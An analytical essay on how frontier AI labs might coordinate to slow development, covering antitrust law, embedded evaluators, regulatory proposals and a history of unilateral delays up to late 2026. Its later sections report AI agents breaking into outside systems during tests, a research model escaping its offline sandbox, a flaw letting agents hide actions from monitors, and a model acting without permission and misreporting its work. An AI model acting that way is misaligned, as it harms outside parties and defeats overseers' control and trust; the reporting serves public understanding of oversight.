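Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply two standards. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes them. Price fixing and dividing up markets are illegal per se, meaning that companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects, and courts have usually treated plain agreements to limit output the same way. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs their harm to competition against their benefits. A company can face a fine of $100 million and an executive ten years in prison, though the Justice Department normally prosecutes only blatant cartels. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

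Lawfare treats a coordinated pause as a hard case under antitrust law. Withholding a model limits output, so an agreement to do it looks at first sight like the kind that courts condemn most readily. The laboratories would answer that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price and said that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. A laboratory that justified a pause by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making much the same defence.

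Agreements to delay a technology can also be illegal without fixing prices. The American government sued the big car makers in 1969 for agreeing to hold back devices that reduced air pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A court might treat AI laboratories differently because they would be holding back something they think endangers the public, rather than something that protects it, but their chief executives can't be sure of that.

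Each laboratory may lawfully slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow. The legal trouble starts when laboratories reach an understanding, though even a public offer carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to tell a rival how they could end a price war. Another article in Lawfare quotes a leading laboratory as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a statement is among the most useful a leader can make in an assurance game, but according to the article, an agreement of this kind presents the antitrust problem in its sharpest form.

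Many other forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Companies can publish safety research, warn one another about security threats and develop common tests, provided each still decides alone what to build and sell. They may also lobby together for a law, since the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover joint appeals to government. The employees' letter of July therefore carried little legal risk. Private exchanges of information are riskier. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can break the law without any agreement on prices, even if the companies share only aggregated data. The regular calls that Musk proposed would need careful rules about what the leaders could discuss.

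Lawyers and economists disagree about how far the antitrust risk extends. Through an alliance called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to a powerful model so that they could look for security flaws. An article in ProMarket, the University of Chicago's publication on competition, then warned that the alliance risked violating section 1. The CEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, cites that warning in its comments on the project. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University wants the agencies to presume that genuine joint research on AI helps competition. The presumption would cover work such as research, testing and validation, so it would not obviously protect companies that agreed to stop doing research.

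Companies have little official guidance on when competitors may collaborate. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024, and in 2026 they were collecting comments on new ones. A comment from the International Center for Law & Economics quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Legal uncertainty can stop companies from cooperating even where a court would have approved. It can also give an unwilling company a respectable excuse, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was happening.

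### What legal protection would change

The simplest antitrust protection is a business review letter. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security, an online forum based at New York University, and that is too slow when the need is urgent. A letter also does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the department can change its position.

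Two existing laws go further. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge registered research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. It was written for companies that do research together, so it fits a shared safety laboratory much better than a pause. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. This law might cover a pause, but officials would have to organise it, so the companies' leaders could not arrange it privately.

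Congress could instead pass an exemption or require the restraint directly. An exemption would make a pact lawful, but any laboratory could still refuse to join, as Joliot did. A legal requirement would bind American companies whether or not their leaders agreed, and they would need no exemption because each would be obeying the law, not a promise to its rivals. The requirement would not cover foreign laboratories.

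### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Even with legal permission, each leader would still be unsure what happens inside the other companies. In September, Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators continuing access to each laboratory. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

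An evaluator could confirm to rivals that a company had kept to an agreed limit without telling them how close it was to a breakthrough. A friend at another laboratory cannot lawfully do this. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how close rivals are to a breakthrough could make a race more dangerous.

Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions,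 which METR can question in public.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each evaluator has begun or agreed to do.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; may publish without approval, subject to redactions |
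| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological section of Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Access limited to that run; a broader second assessment still under negotiation |
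| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Looking inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, but OpenAI's arrangements fall short, as thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The four assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them is responsible for checking whether it follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that he had watched outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access and could not see why they had to. He may have a grievance, but OpenAI itself wrote in a footnote,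 quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers of its reports will at least know where the gaps are.

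Both companies choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Reviewers who get access may still not understand what they examine. During a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted that researchers lack good ways to oversee what many agents are doing together.

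A pact to slow down would need broader access than any of these. An evaluator who studies one large training run cannot confirm that there is no second one. She would need records of how the company uses all its chips, and permission to tell its rivals what she found.

### An early design for a joint pause

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out how developers' tests for dangerous capabilities could trigger a joint halt. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They study the danger, take precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

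Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers formally agree to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and to stop if they find dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but named antitrust law as a serious obstacle. It most threatens the second and third versions, since both rest on an agreement between competitors.

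By late 2026 the industry had parts of the first and third versions. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies share an auditor, but a failed test at one doesn't oblige the other to do anything.

The two-laboratory example shows what the fourth version would add. Suppose, as before, that joint restraint is worth 8, joint racing 4, holding back alone 0 and racing alone 10. If a law now sets a penalty F for racing and inspectors catch a breach with probability q, a laboratory that races faces an expected penalty of qF.

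- If the other holds back, racing is worth 10 − qF and holding back 8, so holding back is better when qF is above 2.
- If the other races, racing is worth 4 − qF and holding back 0, so holding back is better when qF is above 4.

With an expected penalty above 4, holding back is the better choice whatever the other leader does, so neither has to trust the other. The penalty itself must exceed 8 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and 40 if they catch one in ten, so a law without good inspection needs very large fines. The expected penalty must also rise with the prize, and must exceed 12 when racing alone is worth 20. If a leader thinks that one breach could win the contest outright, a fine may come too late to matter, and only a power to block the training run beforehand would work.

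### What the leaders propose

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulation within five weeks in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also agreed on a single American-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Hassabis's July plan centres on such a body. Amodei wanted the government to have more power, through a federal agency that could block a release as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

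In September Amodei set out three steps towards pacing. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for others. Amodei wrote that he had come to support slowing down because researchers could now learn a great deal from models about what goes wrong, whereas the models of 2023 were too weak for them to have learned much from extra time.

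His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned to legislation. Amodei still relies partly on what he calls a race to the top, in which good practice spreads by example. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This uses personal connections without any agreement that antitrust law could forbid. But he no longer thinks the race to the top is enough, and thezvi quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

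He proposed five principles for a federal law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary, describes them.

1. Companies must assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model must wait 60 to 90 days before anyone uses it to improve its successors. An authority could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report.
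5. If capabilities pass certain limits and safeguards have not improved to match, the government may block training or deployment.

States could pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version of the wait and has delayed its next training run.

Altman and Brockman published their statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and those limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They would also require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with proof that people can still monitor what the models are doing. They did not say who would set the limits or punish a company that broke them. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam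 Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

| Proposal | Main demand | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | Testing before release and a standards body | The standards body, by certifying models and restricting access |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators, then joint limits, then a deal with China | Evaluators can report; governments would have to support the rest |
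| Amodei, 30 November | Five principles for federal law | Government, with power to block training and deployment; courts, through liability |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Rising limits on capability, with safeguards at each threshold | Nobody named |

OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, where lower is better. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that came next, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N). A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

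Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a vast amount of text, so perplexity tracks the underlying progress. He published OpenAI's own measurements although they show competitors where the company stands. Publishing them was a real concession, but the figures would show which lab is ahead, not whether any lab has kept a promise.

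Perplexity has serious shortcomings as a measure. OpenAI recommends using it alongside other tests and acknowledges that it had little text the models had not already seen in training, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are nearly the same, though the later model is far more capable because of what came after pretraining. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

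Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of −ln p) of 2,600. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,100, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 10.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on a test passage that none of them had trained on. An outside evaluator with access to every company's models could keep such a passage secret, which is one more reason the companies need one if they want a shared measure.

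### Objections to the plans

Some critics think the plans would protect the companies that wrote them. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant for it. Audits and risk reports cost large and small companies roughly the same, so they burden newcomers more. However, Constantin notes that all three summer plans covered only the most powerful models, which few newcomers can afford to build. A ceiling on capability would hurt the leading company most, because those behind could catch up while it waited. The greater danger to competition is probably who would write the tests. If the expertise comes mainly from the staff of three companies, the standards may fit their methods best.

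Anthropic's lobbying gives the suspicion some support. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed with much of Amodei's second essay but said the company's lobbyists had backed only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Both provisions conflict with what Amodei now recommends. Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws but said he would be glad to be wrong. A company's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its chief executive's writing, though one bill is limited evidence.

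Others object that the plans do too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. The bill addresses the danger of a rival doing so only among companies under American law.

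Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast". If a laboratory took 180 days to build each generation and could do nothing towards the next one during the wait, a delay of 60 to 90 days would slow it by a quarter to a third, and Anthropic's 14 days by about 7 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could carry on with older models. But if AI speeded up the work so that a generation took 30 days to build, the same delay of 60 to 90 days would raise that to 90 to 120 and cut the laboratory's pace by at least two thirds. Yoon is probably right that the rule would do little at first, but it would have the most effect in the runaway case that Amodei fears.

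Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that case-by-case regulation can work, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do later. They fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". thezvi argues that a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without being candid, and that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another for its own use. Neither objection is a reason to leave matters to the leaders, since a friend's judgement is no better than a test at predicting what a model will do.

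The last objection is that legislation will come too late. Amodei wrote in June that policy "moves very slowly" while AI advances rapidly (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes little enthusiasm for his proposals outside Anthropic. A bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and Trump, who preferred a voluntary accord with the companies, has warned that strict rules could slow America down. A business review letter or an agreement under the Defense Production Act would not need Congress, but either would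 need his administration's cooperation.

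## What laboratories have held back on their own

A laboratory can hold back its own work without a new law or a rival's consent. Several have done so, for periods ranging from eleven days to more than three years. Making a real sacrifice that nobody else has promised to match is better evidence of what a leader wants than praising restraint in general.

Such a step could supply some of the trust that an agreement needs. Suppose a leader thinks his rival is equally likely to be sincere, and willing to hold back if others do, or an opportunist who will race. Suppose he also thinks a sincere rival would delay a model unasked 50 per cent of the time, and an opportunist 20 per cent of the time, perhaps for publicity. After a delay, he should put the chance that the rival is sincere at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 per cent. In the two-laboratory example, he needs that chance to be at least two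 thirds before he holds back when racing alone is worth 6, so the delay is just enough. But if delay is also good business, an opportunist might do it 40 per cent of the time, and the chance is only 56 per cent. The commercial motives behind each case therefore matter as much as the length of the delay.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose, but withheld the full version. OpenAI said in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company released a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones over the next nine months.

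| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

In the meantime OpenAI gave the larger versions to outside researchers who studied misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

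OpenAI had little to sell in February 2019, so it lost almost nothing by delaying the full release of GPT-2. The delay drew a lot of attention, and some researchers, including Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. When GPT-3 followed in 2020, OpenAI sold access to it but kept the model private. It cited the risk of misuse as one reason, but by then the policy also brought in revenue.

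Other companies did not follow OpenAI's example. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September 2019, and Google released one with 11 billion parameters in October. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already replicated the full GPT-2 in August with about $50,000 worth of computing.

One person who did follow OpenAI's example was Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had built his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), he explained that developers needed a habit of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. Personal contact persuaded Leahy to withhold his model, but he had no investors or customers, and his copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

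### Two chatbots in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but did not release it at the time. The company later said it held Claude back to do safety research, according to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters feature on the two companies' feud published in Daily Sabah. A 2024 TIME profile dates the decision to the summer of 2022 and reports that Amodei thought it was probably right, though not clear-cut.

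OpenAI had similar projects under way. Some of its staff were working on a "super-assistant", and John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. The company had considered launching a chat tool with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

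Four people familiar with the matter gave Reuters this account anonymously. It fits Kevin Roose's earlier report in the New York Times, from February 2023, that OpenAI's executives feared rivals would release chatbots first. The rumour was probably not the only cause, since OpenAI already had most of the parts, but it explains the hurry.

Reuters does not report who told OpenAI about Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI less than two years earlier, so many people at each company had friends at the other, and the news could easily have travelled through them. The case for personal ties relies on the same friendships to reveal when a laboratory breaks a promise, but in November 2022 there was no promise to break. Altman heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests he knew that Anthropic had deliberately held it back.

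Hearing part of the truth was worse than hearing none of it. Suppose Altman had thought it 75 per cent likely that Anthropic would stay out of the market. If such a rumour is three times as likely when a rival is about to launch as when it is not, hearing it would cut his confidence to 50 per cent, well below two thirds. Anthropic could have announced that it was holding Claude back and under what conditions it would release it. That might have reassured OpenAI, but it would also have confirmed that Anthropic had a product. In 1939 the French had likewise taken Szilard's silence to mean that the plan for secrecy was dead.

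Anthropic said it delayed Claude's release for safety reasons, and it is hard to find a commercial motive beyond the ordinary difficulties of a young company with no product on sale. The delay probably set the company back far more than anyone there foresaw. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and by Reuters' estimate Anthropic spent about three years catching up. Google, which had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from the public, announced a competitor to ChatGPT in February 2023. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

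### Secrecy that pays

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's test scores but leaves out its size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

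OpenAI also considered how releasing GPT-4 would affect its rivals, according to an accompanying document on the model's risks. It asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up the race, and they expected that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would help. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, having finished training it the previous August.

Google soon became more secretive too. It published the size of its PaLM model, 540 billion parameters, in 2022, but left the size out of its report on PaLM 2 in May 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had further tightened its rules on publishing. According to seven current and former researchers, papers on generative AI that it considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing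 the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Others said the company had blocked work that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the lab still published research on security flaws after giving the companies affected time to fix them.

Papers withheld to protect the public and papers withheld to protect a lead are equally invisible to outsiders, but companies treat the two kinds of material differently. A company that fears misuse has reason to show the work to outside experts, withhold only the dangerous parts, and explain what would make publication safe. Breit's committee did much of this in 1940, when it circulated sensitive papers among researchers and promised to print them later. A company protecting its lead withholds whatever would help a competitor, whether or not it could hurt anyone,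 and hides it most carefully from the people best able to understand it.

On this test, OpenAI seems to have held back GPT-2 mostly because of danger, since it shared the larger models with researchers, studied the harm and then released everything. GPT-4 is a mixed case. Details of its training could help a careless developer build something similar, and OpenAI said it would show more to outsiders who could advise it on what to publish. But a parameter count is of little use to a criminal, and Sutskever put competition first. DeepMind's reported rules look mainly commercial, because a six-month wait protects a lead but doesn't make a dangerous method safe, and hiding an unflattering result doesn't reduce danger.

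Rivals copied secrecy quickly because each company gains from it whatever the others do. In terms of the two-laboratory example, secrecy does not require either laboratory to trust the other.

### Pauses after the break-ins of 2026

In 2026 models from four laboratories broke into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates on which the companies admitted it:

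- OpenAI on 21 July, after its agents had entered Hugging Face
- Anthropic on 30 July, after it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three organisations that Claude had hacked
- Meta on 5 August
- Google on 18 September, over three break-ins in May that it disclosed after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

OpenAI and Anthropic then announced pauses in training. Google and Meta announced no comparable pause at the time, so an incident does not always lead laboratories to pause.

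The second cause of OpenAI's August pause was a finding about Astra, the model it was preparing for release. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical abilities in cyberattack, and it paused some of the work on the model (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI named the break-in and the Astra finding as its reasons for slowing down.

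OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company had temporarily stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or reach the internet. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI had moved it to safer systems. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

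OpenAI admitted significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added 20 per cent to the monitored models' computing use. But it also had strong commercial reasons to act. A company whose agents break into other people's systems faces lawsuits and lost customers, and would have trouble selling a model even better at hacking. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, ten days after the announcement. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

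OpenAI described its two-week pause in the past tense, so it was probably over before anyone outside knew of it, which left rivals hardly any chance to respond. Altman called for industry-wide standards and said OpenAI would meanwhile keep working on safety by itself, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Meta seemed to be doing the opposite, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, though a headline is weak evidence.

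Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. Anthropic had had three break-ins of its own, and had the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to prevent another. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but neither company presented its pause as a response to the other's.

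OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model that was supposed to work offline got out through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it gave the restart date as 1 October, eleven days after the escape.

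During the pause, OpenAI used teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, including ways to escape the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

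In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI said that this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. The pause lasted only eleven days, and no rival announced that it would wait. A factory that shuts after an accident also loses money and has to fix the fault before reopening, whatever its competitors do. Pauses after a break-in are therefore fairly weak evidence that a laboratory would slow down for the sake of everyone's safety.

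### Delays that no break-in forced

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model finished difficult tasks more often than its predecessor but was worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, and it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the model scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

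The decision came only eight days after the escape on 20 September, but did not follow directly from it, because a different model had escaped. OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for the following month, and announced this the day before its annual developer conference, when good news would have been especially useful. However, customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra, and few of them want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI also still plans to refine the underlying model, which may shape later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company was holding back. No rival announced that it was shelving a model in response.

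Mark Zuckerberg revealed Meta's delay only afterwards, so rivals could not have matched it at the time. On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he wrote that Meta had put off shipping Muse for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post. He said Meta had not asked everyone else to do the same first, and "just did it as part of our day-to-day work". He gave no dates, and Muse is a family of models. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad"* (2026) describes the delayed product as a personal AI agent, while ETV Bharat calls it a frontier model. It is therefore unclear whether the delay came before or after the break-in that Meta disclosed in August.

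Zuckerberg's explanation is openly commercial. He argues that people will not use agents that ignore their wishes, that laboratories are liable for the harm their models cause, and that any laboratory neglecting alignment will fall behind. If he is right, holding back a faulty model is in a laboratory's own interest whatever its rivals do, and no pact is needed. The argument covers faults that customers notice and courts can punish, but not a model that pleases its users while speeding up a dangerous race, or a disaster too large for any company to pay for. On the danger of a race, Zuckerberg said Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people, which is also its business, instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

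Anthropic has done the most to slow down without an incident forcing it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks would give Anthropic time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an AP story, he said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its general pledge to pause alone.

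Amodei called six weeks substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so by that measure six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve did then. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but that is his own account and he gave no amounts.

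The delay also has commercial benefits. Stolen weights would give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable property. Chips that are not pretraining a model can serve customers or run experiments, although nothing public shows how Anthropic is using them. A reputation for caution helps the company recruit, as Amodei has said. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do much damage, though a six-month delay would be a harder test.

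Within hours OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence, which Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, with some sarcasm about who was in a position to do something. OpenAI did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down. By early December nobody had said they would, though only a few days had passed.

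### How often a rival did the same

The table counts a case as matched only if a rival laboratory began holding back the same kind of thing while the first laboratory was still doing so, and the rival had no incident of its own that would explain the decision.

| What the laboratory held back | How long | After an incident? | Ended? | Matched by a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full GPT-2 (2019) | Nearly nine months | No | Yes | No; one student followed |
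| Anthropic: first Claude (2022) | Up to about a year | No | Yes | No; OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT |
| OpenAI: technical details of GPT-4 (2023) | Since March 2023 | No | No | Yes, by Google |
| Google DeepMind: strategic papers (reported 2025) | Six months each | No | No end reported | No new case reported |
| OpenAI: training runs (August 2026) | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Yes | Yes | No; Anthropic's pause had its own cause |
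| Anthropic: riskier training environments (August 2026) | Several weeks | Yes | Apparently | No |
| Meta: Muse (before mid-September 2026) | Several months | Unclear | Apparently | No; rivals learned of it afterwards |
| OpenAI: frontier training and tool use (September 2026) | Eleven days | Yes | Yes, on 1 October | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Since 28 September | No | Not by 18 November | No |
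| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November 2026) | At least six weeks | No | No; due to end in January | Not by early December |

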